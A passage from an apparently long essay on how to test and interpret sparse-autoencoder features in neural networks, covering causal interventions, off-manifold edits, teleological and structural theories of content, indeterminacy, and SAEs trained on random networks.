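Researchers can also apply causal tests to a model that doesn't use language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, which analyses light recorded by the IceCube detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event as an activation of 256 numbers, and a small attached network, the direction head, uses that activation to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on these activations and ran three checks on the features, using separate simulated events to find features and to test them.

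The first check, association, requires a feature to distinguish events with some property from events without it. Feature 640 fired on bright, clean events, meaning those with a lot of light and few unreliable pulses. When one such event was compared with a dim, noisy one, the feature fired more strongly on the bright, clean event 91% of the time.

The second check is selectivity. Bright, clean events differ from others in many ways, so the researchers compared events that were similar in five other respects, including the number of pulses and the total light. The figure fell to 79%, still high enough to pass. Most of the 1,024 features didn't correspond to any property the researchers tested.

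The third check is causal relevance. The researchers ablated features, rescaled them and copied in values from contrasting events. They then compared the results with those of the same edits to other features that fired about as often. Ablating feature 640 changed the direction head's error by 0.034 degrees, while ablating unrelated features changed it by 0.024. Replacing the whole activation with the average one moved the estimate by about 56 degrees. The direction head was evidently making almost no use of feature 640.

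Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a second head, on the same activations, to predict how wrong the first head's estimate would be. This time, ablating feature 640 increased the predicted error by roughly a third, far more than ablating any control did. A feature can therefore affect one part of a system and not another, so an ablation that changes nothing shows only that the part being tested doesn't depend on the feature.

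They also looked for the direction in the activations that the direction head was most sensitive to. One direction accounted for 98% of the total sensitivity and was nearly the same when they repeated the analysis on different events. It didn't match any property they could name, but moving activations along the most sensitive directions changed the head's estimates.

Intervention confirmed that this undescribed direction matters, but it didn't confirm any particular claim about the direction. A minority of events dominate the total, and for the typical event the direction accounted for none of the head's sensitivity. The effect of an edit also varied from event to event and didn't correspond to any simple operation, such as a fixed rotation, so the researchers could predict that an edit would change the estimate but not how.

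### Well-recovered features that do nothing

An SAE can find the right direction and still give researchers a feature that does nothing when they ablate it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed this in a toy model whose true features were known. Bal counted a true feature as recovered if an SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. A well-trained SAE recovered all 22 of the features that the model represented well. But two of the matching SAE features, both with similarities above 0.999, never fired when the true feature was present, so ablating them had no effect. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened with three of the 18 recovered features. The paper's headline figure of 77% comes from an earlier run and is misleading, because only one of that run's 17 matches that had no effect was close enough to count as recovered.

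The two failures in the good SAE occurred because the toy model had stored pairs of true features in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single direction for each pair. An SAE feature can't have negative strength, so it was active for one member of the pair and inactive for the other. Steering could still control the other member if Bal reversed the sign. In five such pairs, steering this way moved the intended feature 143 to 310 times as much as the others, while ablation had no effect.

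These features were inert in the SAE, but the toy model still used the information they were supposed to capture. Bal's result therefore differs from the neutrino result, in which the direction head did not use information that was available to it. Bal's result also comes mostly from an artificial setting. In a small check on GPT-2, an SAE recovered seven of 83 concepts, and one of the seven was inert.

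In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a more general reason not to infer effects from correlations. Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal on natural text, and the model's output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. More natural text wouldn't reveal this, because the two numbers would still be equal. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, observations can't determine the effect of moving an activation in a direction in which the observed activations never vary.

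They also tested this on four language models, with tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. They predicted the effect of ablating each feature in two ways, using either a straight-line fit between the feature's strength and the model's output or the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a very small change in the activation. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient gave the right direction of change in 91 to 97% of cases and the straight-line fit in 17 to 35%. The fit was right less than half the time partly because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong.

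In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that a standard method ranked first hardly changed the probability, but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

Gradients can be used to predict the effect of editing any direction, with or without a label, including a random one that represents nothing. A correct prediction of this kind shows that the calculation about the model was right, but not what the feature represents. An intervention supports a claim about content only if the prediction follows from that claim, as when Gurnee and colleagues predicted the line break from a position on the curve.

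### Edits outside the natural range

An intervention can also put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. For instance, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by giving them negative strengths, and some steering experiments multiply a feature's strength by as much as 15.

Even copying values between two ordinary runs can push activations outside their natural range. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, including the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that this happens for nearly any shape after enough swaps. They also found edited activations outside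 the natural range in three common methods they examined, including SAEs.

Such edits are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But they can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, and the output may then change just as predicted, but for a reason unrelated to the model's ordinary behaviour.

An ablation result can mislead about how a model uses a feature. One feature in PolarBERT tends to get stronger as the amount of light in an event increases, and ablating it increased the direction head's error by up to 15 degrees. The error was lowest at the feature's natural strength and grew when Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues moved the feature either up or down. They concluded that the head depends on the feature being near its usual value and does not use a higher value as a measure of more light.

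One solution is to move activations only through natural values. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "Which day comes four days after Monday?" The model's average activations for the seven days form a loop. When the researchers moved an activation along the loop, the most likely answer passed through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line across the middle, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any nearby day.

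They found the same contrast with people's ages, which lie along an open curve. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.999 with differences in the model's answers, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect when a model represents a bell curve. Steering in a straight line to shift the bell curve's average from 300 to 500 also made it much too wide, while steering along the natural path kept its width about the same.

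This solution works only when researchers know the natural path. If they don't, they can at least check whether an edited activation is unusual. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures the edited activation's distance from the average natural one, allowing for how much each direction normally varies. By default it flags distances greater than 2 and marks a flagged edit as suspect if it also has a sizeable effect. That threshold is too strict for most purposes, since natural activations in a bell-shaped distribution with 100 dimensions typically lie about 10 from the average. It might be better to compare the distance with those of natural activations not used to estimate the average. Grant and colleagues instead trained their swaps to keep edited activations close to natural ones, and in a model with seven billion parameters this worked without reducing the swaps' accuracy.

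### Backups and rival contents

An ablation can also fail to change the output because other components have the same effect. If two features both represent that a city is in Texas, removing either one might make no difference, and a researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. This could plausibly happen in practice, since Lindsey and colleagues thought that Haiku's two-step reasoning about Dallas existed alongside a shortcut straight from the city to the answer.

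The natural response is to remove related features together. In the neutrino model, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues ablated 194 features that all became weaker as events became noisier, and the direction head's error changed by only 0.02 degrees. Three of their four SAEs gave this kind of result. The fourth gave a change of about 10 degrees, but its group included a feature that was important for reconstructing the activation in general. The direction head receives only the activation they edited, so the missing information couldn't have reached it by another route. Most components of a language model are harder to isolate, and researchers can group features only if they have an idea of what the features share.

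A successful intervention can be consistent with several accounts of what a feature represents. In the Dallas experiment, the swapped features could represent the states of Texas and California, or only which city is the capital. Šekrst and Geld make the same point about the experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" through an NLA. The edited state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

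Supporters of intervention, like those who rely on responses, can reply that further tests will separate the rival accounts. If the California features represent the state, inserting them into a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas should make the model answer "Los Angeles". If they represent only the capital, inserting them should make it answer "Sacramento" or have no clear effect.

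But here too, researchers need rival accounts before they can design the next experiment. For example, Sun and colleagues know that feature 14325 affects Gemma's predictions, but they don't know what it represents, if anything. Some parts of a system have large effects without representing anything. A computer's power supply affects everything the computer does, but it doesn't represent the files on the disk. An intervention can show that a feature affects a model's behavior, but researchers need something more, such as the feature's role in the system, to explain why those effects involve representation.

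## The view that a feature's role in the system fixes its content

Many philosophers think a state represents something only if it has the job of carrying information about that thing to the rest of the system. A computer's power supply affects everything inside the machine, and its output can dip when the mains voltage drops, but it doesn't represent the mains voltage because no other part of the computer uses the dips as information about it. Researchers can get good evidence of a feature's job by observing what it responds to and by intervening on it, but these tests don't give the feature that job. A doctor can likewise discover what a heart is for by watching it or stopping it, although neither makes pumping blood the heart's function.

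The main argument for this view is that representations can be wrong. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of a state in a frog's brain that usually responds to flies but occasionally to a bee. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and responding to the bee was not a mistake. By the same reasoning, Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature could not have been wrong about the 19% of its tokens that were not in Arabic script. The state's effects don't distinguish the two cases either, because the frog snaps at both flies and bees. We can call one of these responses an error only if we know what the state is supposed to respond to, and a list of its causes and effects doesn't include that.

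### What a state is for

A state's history can explain what the state is supposed to do. Biologists commonly explain functions this way. Hearts, for example, are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts to survive and reproduce. Ruth Millikan applied the idea to representation in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), and theories of this kind are called teleological. On these theories, a state's content is the condition that explains why evolution or learning preserved the mechanism behind it, and the state is in error when it occurs without that condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give the example of neurons in the visual cortex that evolved to detect edges. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, these neurons respond to edges that aren't there, so they misrepresent the scene.

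Teleological theories differ on whether some states count as errors. Suppose a frog snaps at a small black pellet. On some theories, the content of the frog's state depends on the job of the mechanism that produced it. If that job is to detect small dark moving things, the state was correct. Millikan looks instead to the systems that use the state. The frog's digestion needed food, so on her view the state was wrong.

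Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends the approach to learning within a single lifetime. Shea defines a task function as an outcome that a system achieves reliably and that has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by the outcome's contribution to keeping the system going. A state's content is the information that explains how the system achieves the outcome, and errors in the state help to explain the system's failures. The account suits language models, which have no evolutionary history but do learn from feedback.

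In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) requires only that a representation makes some behaviour robust, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. Yetman imagines someone navigating with a map of Toronto turned the wrong way round. The person reliably gets lost but is still using a map of Toronto. This is a good objection to basing content on present success, but less of a problem for theories based on history, since the map had its content before anyone misread it. Yetman's conditions also don't mention error, so they don't help decide whether the Arabic feature made mistakes.

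### Correspondence and ability

The accounts so far mostly concern what single states indicate. In a map, by contrast, the relations between parts match the relations between places. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to language models. The standard biological example is a rat's place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations have strong connections, so the network matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to some models of route planning, rats use this network to find the shortest path.

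Correspondences are too common for one to be enough for representation. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and the system's success must depend on how well they match the external ones. The correspondence that meets both requirements fixes the content. The representation is wrong where the relations don't match, as when a rat's place cells link two locations with a wall between them and the rat plans a route through the wall.

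Williams finds some evidence of sensitivity in an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who extracted a vector that a language model added to its activation when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model was apparently using a relation between activations, but that relation might match the one between countries and their capitals, or only the one between words that often occur together. These two relations can differ, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". To find out which one the model's relation matches, Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit each more closely and seeing which adjustment improves performance more.

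This account can narrow down the content of an undescribed feature, because the feature's shape rules out many possibilities. A loop of seven points, like the one Wurgaft and colleagues found for days of the week, can't mirror a quantity that only increases. But it could equally well mirror the seven notes of a major scale, and only the way later layers use the loop would show which one it mirrors.

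Adrian Cussins proposed in 1990 that some contents consist in abilities. A motorcyclist can know how fast she is going without being able to give a figure in miles per hour. Her knowledge consists in being able to brake in time, lean into a bend and keep up with traffic at that speed, and a theorist specifies its content by describing these abilities. Error is mainly a failure to guide action correctly, such as taking the bend too fast. Similarly, we could specify the content of Claude 3.5 Haiku's line-length curve partly as the ability to break lines in the right place, without needing a word for what the curve tracks. But a failure can have many causes, so we need one of the other accounts to determine when a particular state was at fault.

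Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of representation in several formats. If so, researchers don't have to apply the same one of these accounts to every feature.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes experiments to test three conditions that most of these accounts share. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb.

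To test for information, she trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict words' parts of speech from BERT's activations, then tries it on new sentences. The measure behind this test is mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation h. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the distinction.

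The test for whether a model uses a property is a selective ablation. The ablation should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, leave probes for other properties unchanged, and worsen the model's output in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50%. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, it still has the information that the subject is singular, and the ablation has changed something else.

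To test for misrepresentation, the researcher shifts BERT's activations until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, changing as little else as possible. If BERT then becomes more likely to accept the sentence, its earlier mistake probably came from a state that misrepresented the word. If the activations had contained no information about parts of speech, there would have been no representation to correct.

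Millière and Buckner caution that passing the first two tests is not enough, because a state that is only a link in a causal chain can also carry information and affect the output. The third test also needs a theory of function to determine which value was correct. In the BERT example, English grammar seems to settle this only because the researcher has already assumed that the state's function is to track parts of speech.

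### Testing for error without a label

Harding's experiments all begin with a labelled property, so they can't be applied directly to an undescribed feature. Testing such a feature requires another standard of correctness, which could come from how language models are trained. Training rewards a model for predicting how a text continues, so by this standard a feature has the right value when that value helps the model predict the actual continuation.

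A researcher could test whether the casino pair, features 7541 and 2009 in Gemma 2 2B, carries information about the text. She would take long documents written by people and note which words tend to follow each feature in the first half of each document. If the pair carries information, knowing which feature is active should help her predict the words that follow in the second half, even after she accounts for the words just before them. She has to do this within each document because Sun and colleagues found that the pair's apparent meaning changes from one document to another.

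To test whether the model uses the two features, she could remove both and measure how much worse it predicts the text. Its predictions should worsen more than when she removes other features that fire about as often, and mostly for words that are more common after one feature of the pair fires than after the other does. Sun and colleagues' steering experiment is encouraging because it showed that the pair affects what the model writes.

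A finding of misrepresentation might look like this. In the document about the casino, the text moves on to the search for a buyer, but the feature that goes with facts about the casino stays active for another thirty tokens. During that stretch the model keeps expecting words about the casino. The researcher replaces the feature with its opposite, at the average strength it has in other passages about the buyer that the model predicts well. The model's prediction error falls from 4.1 bits per token to 3.4. When she makes the same replacement in passages where the casino feature was appropriate, the error rises from 3.0 bits to 3.8. Swapping unrelated features changes neither figure by more than 0.1. (The scenario and numbers are invented.)

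She could do all this without knowing what the pair represents or writing the word "buyer" in her notes. She would find the stretch by comparing the words that follow with the words that usually follow each feature. The result would suggest that each feature can be active at the right or wrong time, which is hard to explain if the pair represents nothing.

The replacement might instead only make words about buyers more likely, which would improve predictions in that stretch whatever had caused the error. To rule this out, a better test would add a second task, such as asking the model to choose a heading for the current passage. If the pair holds the topic, correcting it should improve the model's choice of heading as well as its next-word predictions.

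Correction can also improve a system that represents nothing. Turning down a radio that is too loud makes it easier to listen to, even though the volume knob's setting did not misrepresent anything. Feature 14325, which seems to regulate Gemma's confidence, could be like the knob. If it were always a little too strong, reducing it would improve the model's predictions everywhere. It would be a better candidate for representation if its strength tracked how predictable the text was, and if the model's errors came from places where the feature failed to track this. Even a feature that passed all these tests could have several possible contents that agree on every passage.

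### Measuring a feature's effects across contexts

A role includes effects, and these may vary from one context to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much they vary for features from three types of SAE, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on a text with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, then ran it again with one feature removed from the reconstruction. The effect of removal in context c is

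Δ(c) = scores without the feature − scores with it,

where the scores, called logits, are the numbers from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token. Comparing two reconstructions ensures that the SAE's own errors don't count as effects of the feature.

The researchers repeated this in up to 64 contexts per feature and compared the directions of the effects, starting with the average cosine similarity between pairs. An average near 1 means that removing the feature has nearly the same effect in every context, apart from differences in size. A low average is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when all the effects lie on one line. For example, if two of four effects point one way and two point exactly the opposite way, two pairs have a similarity of 1 and four have a similarity of −1, so the average is −1/3. The researchers therefore also tested for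 a shared line, a few distinct directions, or a small number of dimensions that contained most of the variation.

Hoang and colleagues expected the answer to depend on the feature's role. They call a feature value-like if it corresponds to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in, and pointer-like if it corresponds to an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. They found the value-like features by searching for those that could change which country the model assigned to a city. The pointer-like features were those active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying, applying made-up rules and translating.

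Reusable effects were rare in both groups. Of 10,632 value-like features with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the type of SAE, had a looser structure, with effects that usually varied along several directions but stayed mostly within a few dimensions. The pointer-like group had 239 entries, counting a feature once for each task in which it appeared. Of these, three had a consistent direction, three stayed within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 fitted none of the categories.

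The pointer-like features still mattered a great deal. In a task where the model had to find certain words in a prompt and give the matching label, removing nine such features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine similar features chosen at random left it at 93.6% on average.

Hoang and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why a feature that always does the same job can have different effects on particular words. A feature that helps the model to copy, for example, must make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" in another. Researchers therefore shouldn't dismiss an undescribed feature because its effects are scattered. But an artefact of the SAE could have scattered effects too, and the geometry alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Measuring each effect relative to the prompt would help, for instance by testing how much removing the feature lowers the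 score of the word that the model should copy. The study also covers only one layer of one small model, and it could not classify many of the features.

### Whether a role counts as a description

Researchers could describe a feature by its effects on other features, for example as "whatever strengthens feature 812 and suppresses feature 4410" (the numbers are invented). Science has often relied on descriptions like this. Biologists described genes by their role in inheritance for decades before anyone knew they were made of DNA.

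But this describes the state, not what the state represents. A description of the content would be something like "whatever condition makes it right to raise 812 and suppress 4410". Like the description of the forgotten rose colour in McDowell's example, this picks out the right thing, if there is one, but nobody could learn from it what that thing is.

Such a description tells us more when we understand the other features in it. If features 812 and 4410 promote French and English words respectively, the original feature is active when French is the better choice, which is close to an ordinary label. If 812 and 4410 are as obscure as the original feature, we learn only how the three are connected.

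A reasonable standard for a description is that someone who has it could judge what value the feature should have in a new case. The description in terms of French and English would meet this standard. A record of the passages on which each of the casino features improves predictions might also meet it, by specifying the content largely through examples. By this standard, a role can count as a description even if it is long or refers to features by number, but a feature does not have a description merely because it has a role.

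### Whether training supplies the right functions

The most common objection to applying these theories to language models is that the models learn only from text. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020), an octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to answer in place of one of them. It has never come across a coconut, so it is hard to see how its signals could be about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the corresponding question of how lists of numbers inside a language model can refer to things in the world without depending on people's interpretation.

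Their answer has two parts. First, a model's states carry information about the world indirectly, because people who were in contact with the world wrote its training text. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people in the same way. Second, training can give those states the function of carrying this information. When developers train a model to give answers that human judges prefer, and the judges prefer accurate ones, training favours internal states that track the facts.

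Grindrod (2024) objects that the stage of training in which judges reward answers is too minor to determine whether a model's states have content, because most of the model's abilities come from learning to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content depends on which standard of success shaped a state, not on how much the state improved the model. Their reply is sound, but a harder problem is that judges can only reward answers they believe are accurate, so this stage may give a model's states the function of tracking what judges will accept.

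Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict text can be enough. Their best example is a model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, and when researchers changed a square in this record, the model's predictions changed to match. They admit that games have unusually clear rules. Williams is more cautious about ordinary text. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would become the wrong answer but remain the most probable next word. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed at its task by predicting "Warsaw", although Williams allows that it might track real capitals as a step towards predicting words.

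This dispute is mostly about whether models represent the world or only text. It is less of a threat to the idea that an undescribed feature has some content, because a feature's content can be a property of text. Prediction could, for example, give a feature the function of tracking line length or the current topic.

Training might still not have given the feature under study a function. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model learns a distinction only if it helps with prediction, and that some of these distinctions won't match human concepts. If so, a feature can have a function whether or not anyone can describe it. But learning also produces by-products, just as evolution produced the sound a heart makes. And training shaped the model, not the SAE, so it gave no function to a feature that is an artefact of the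 SAE. Researchers with saved copies of the model from different stages of training could check whether its predictions on the relevant texts improved when the feature appeared.

If a feature's content depends on the model's history, an untrained model whose random starting values happened to be identical to those of a trained model would represent nothing, even though the two would behave identically in every experiment. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this strange consequence. It means that no test of a finished model could establish content by itself. This matters little in practice, since developers know how they trained their models. Harding avoids the issue by letting the researcher choose the task against which to judge success. That makes the tests easier to run, but a feature's content then depends partly on the researcher's choice.

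### Roles that involve the whole system

Another objection is that roles may be holistic. If a feature's content depends on its relations to every other feature, a change anywhere in the model could change the content of every feature. Millière and Buckner raise this problem for conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept's meaning comes from its place in a network of inferences. Further training usually changes many of a model's parameters slightly, so on a strict version of this theory it would make all the model's feature labels out of date.

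Theories based on tasks are less vulnerable because they count only the parts of a role that help explain success. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's. The map doesn't represent this, since nobody's navigation depends on it. Similarly, a change to how a model writes poetry need not affect the content of a feature that helps it break lines.

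Even the relevant part of a feature's role may be too large to use. One feature can affect the score of every token in the vocabulary, and Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that these effects often differ from one context to the next. A complete list of these effects would be accurate, but nobody could learn anything from it.

The usual reply is that a good account leaves out most of the detail. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network with thirteen variables checks whether its first two inputs match, whether its last two match, and whether those two answers agree. Its first hidden layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs, and the two neurons have equal values exactly when the inputs match. A circuit with seven variables therefore captures the computation, with one variable in place of each pair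 of neurons and none for the second hidden layer. The role of the first pair of neurons can then be described briefly as registering whether the first two inputs match.

Geiger and colleagues knew both the network's weights and the circuit they were looking for. For an undescribed feature in a large model, researchers know the weights but not the circuit, and there may not be a short one to find. They can still work out the feature's role in a limited context, such as how it affects whether the model refuses a request. That account could be short enough to use and test, but it would not cover what the feature does elsewhere.

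## The view that some features have no definite content

Sceptics question whether a feature has a definite content for researchers to find, as all the views so far assume. Some philosophers deny that states inside a thinker literally have content, or hold that several contents can fit one state equally well. Some interpretability researchers suspect that many features are products of the method used to find them, not part of the model. If any of these sceptics is right about an undescribed feature, researchers may be looking for a definite content that doesn't exist.

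### "As if" content

McDowell claims that subpersonal content is only "as if" content. A gardener talks this way when she says that a young sunflower is looking for the sun. Her description lets us predict which way the plant will turn, but the plant isn't looking for anything. Its stem grows faster on one side than on the other. On his view, Marr's zero-crossings and Chomsky's tacit rules also have only "as if" content. We can talk as if the visual system registers edges, provided we remember that only the person sees anything.

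John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a different argument. He argued that a mental state always represents its object under some aspect. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, even though they are the same substance. Searle thought that facts about the brain and behaviour could never distinguish these two desires, and that only a link to consciousness could. A state that could never become conscious would therefore have no real content. On this view, some activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku make a line break more likely as the line fills up, which helps Haiku predict text, but nothing in Haiku represents the number of characters in the line.

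The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this view conflicts with how cognitive scientists work, and with analyses of subpersonal representation by Tyler Burge, Frances Egan and José Luis Bermúdez. Successful theories like Marr's attribute content to inaccessible states. Gurnee and colleagues had similar success with Haiku, predicting its line breaks by treating a position on a curve as a count.

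Searle could answer that an "as if" description can be useful without being true, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would prove him wrong. But in *Consciousness and accessibility*, a reply to Searle, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether these states count as mental. Researchers who study features can reasonably take the same attitude. They can still use an "as if" content to learn what a feature tracks and to predict what the model will do when the feature changes. The objection also applies equally to features with excellent labels, so it is no special reason to doubt features without descriptions.

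### Flies, food and dark specks

More troublingly, a state may have content but no single content. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond, these things are mostly flies, and flies are food. The state that triggers the snap might therefore represent a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food. Suppose the frog snaps 100 times, at 85 nutritious flies, five flies with no food value and ten specks of dirt. It made no mistakes if the state represents small dark moving things, ten if it represents flies, and 15 if it represents food. Everything else that happened is the same under all three interpretations.

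Jerry Fodor used this case against theories that base content on biological function. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, he argued that if flies and small dark moving things always occur together, snapping at one is as adaptive as snapping at the other, so evolution can't have favoured either description. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, which is why a heart's function is to pump and not to make a sound. This doesn't settle the frog's case, because detecting the speck, catching the fly and digesting it all helped frogs survive. Philosophers who accept the reply still disagree about what the frog represents, with Karen Neander arguing for the small dark thing and Millikan for food.

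Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, suggests that neither side is wrong. The two sides can't agree even on what answer a good theory should give, and Bergman thinks the best explanation is that the frog's state has several contents, each useful for explaining something. The content "small dark thing" explains what makes the frog snap, and "food" explains why snapping evolved, so we lose nothing by not picking one as the only content.

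This kind of indeterminacy has limits, since nobody thinks the frog represents helicopters. Bergman compares it to the word "bald", which has borderline cases but clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Saul Kripke found a puzzle in Wittgenstein that involves a much wider indeterminacy. Any record of how people have used a word fits endlessly many rules for using it in future, just as endlessly many curves pass through the same set of points. If content were that indeterminate, nothing could count as a mistake.

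An undescribed feature can look like Kripke's puzzle to someone who has seen only twenty excerpts, perhaps because that is too little evidence. Learning how later layers use the feature could rule out most of the candidate contents. Bergman (2024) examines how much indeterminacy a theory of content can accept.

### A feature with two contents

Sometimes more evidence wouldn't settle what a feature represents. If a model could process only text in lines of 80 characters, and one of its features grew steadily stronger along each line, that feature could represent the number of characters so far or the number left. Because these numbers always add up to 80, every input that fits one interpretation also fits the other.

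Interventions can't show whether the feature represents the number of characters used, *c*, or the number remaining, *r*, either. The model should start a new line when the next word, of length *w*, doesn't fit. We can write this condition as *c* + *w* > 80 or as *w* > *r*, which are equivalent because *r* = 80 − *c*. After 72 characters, for example, a ten-character word doesn't fit, because 72 + 10 is more than 80, or because only eight spaces are left. If a researcher resets the feature to its usual value at 65 characters, both accounts predict that the word will now fit. Reading the model's weights wouldn't help, because a neuron that computes *c* + *w* − 80 also computes *w* − *r*, and neither would looking at its training, which rewarded correct line breaks that both accounts explain equally well.

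We could say the feature has two contents, or one content with two descriptions. Philosophers have the same choice with triangles, since every closed figure with three straight sides also has three angles. Either way, both descriptions are short and clear, so the problem isn't a lack of words. Labelled features can also be indeterminate in more ordinary ways. A feature for formal writing, for example, has no exact boundary if "formal" has none. So indeterminacy is a poor reason to trust labelled features more than undescribed ones.

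### SAEs trained on random networks

The technical doubt is that a feature may be a product of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the usual measures of feature quality by training SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

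- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with random values for every parameter, matched to the average and spread of the trained values
- a similar random model that kept the trained token embeddings
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of every token, so that a word never looked the same twice

For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features, then used each description to judge whether the feature fired on the tokens marked in a passage. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores stayed near chance. The random versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. The scores distinguished trained from random versions better in the smallest models.

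One feature from a fully random network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as covering nouns for people or entities with authority over something. That description is wrong, but the feature did respond consistently to a token. A random network can produce such features because it preserves patterns already present in text. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active causes and D gives each one a direction. Multiplying by random weights W gives

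Wx = (WD)z,

which contains the same few causes along new directions. An SAE may be able to find them even though the network never learned anything about them. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplication, but experiments with toy data suggest that these can preserve the patterns or even sharpen them.

Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They don't conclude that features of trained models are meaningless. One measure, the number of different tokens a feature fires on, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models this number increased in later layers, and some features that fired on many different tokens still had good descriptions. Features of random networks mostly fired on only one or a few. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their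 results with those from randomised networks and measure how abstract features are.

Neither recommendation requires a label. A researcher could train SAEs on copies of the model with random weights and check whether any of the resulting features respond to the same passages as an undescribed feature. If some do, the undescribed feature's responses to those passages are not evidence that the model learned to represent anything. The casino pair in Gemma 2 2B would probably pass this test, because each feature fires on long stretches of varied text. Steering the pair also changed the topic of Gemma's writing, which couldn't happen in a random network because its output isn't coherent.

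### Dictionaries that change with the training run

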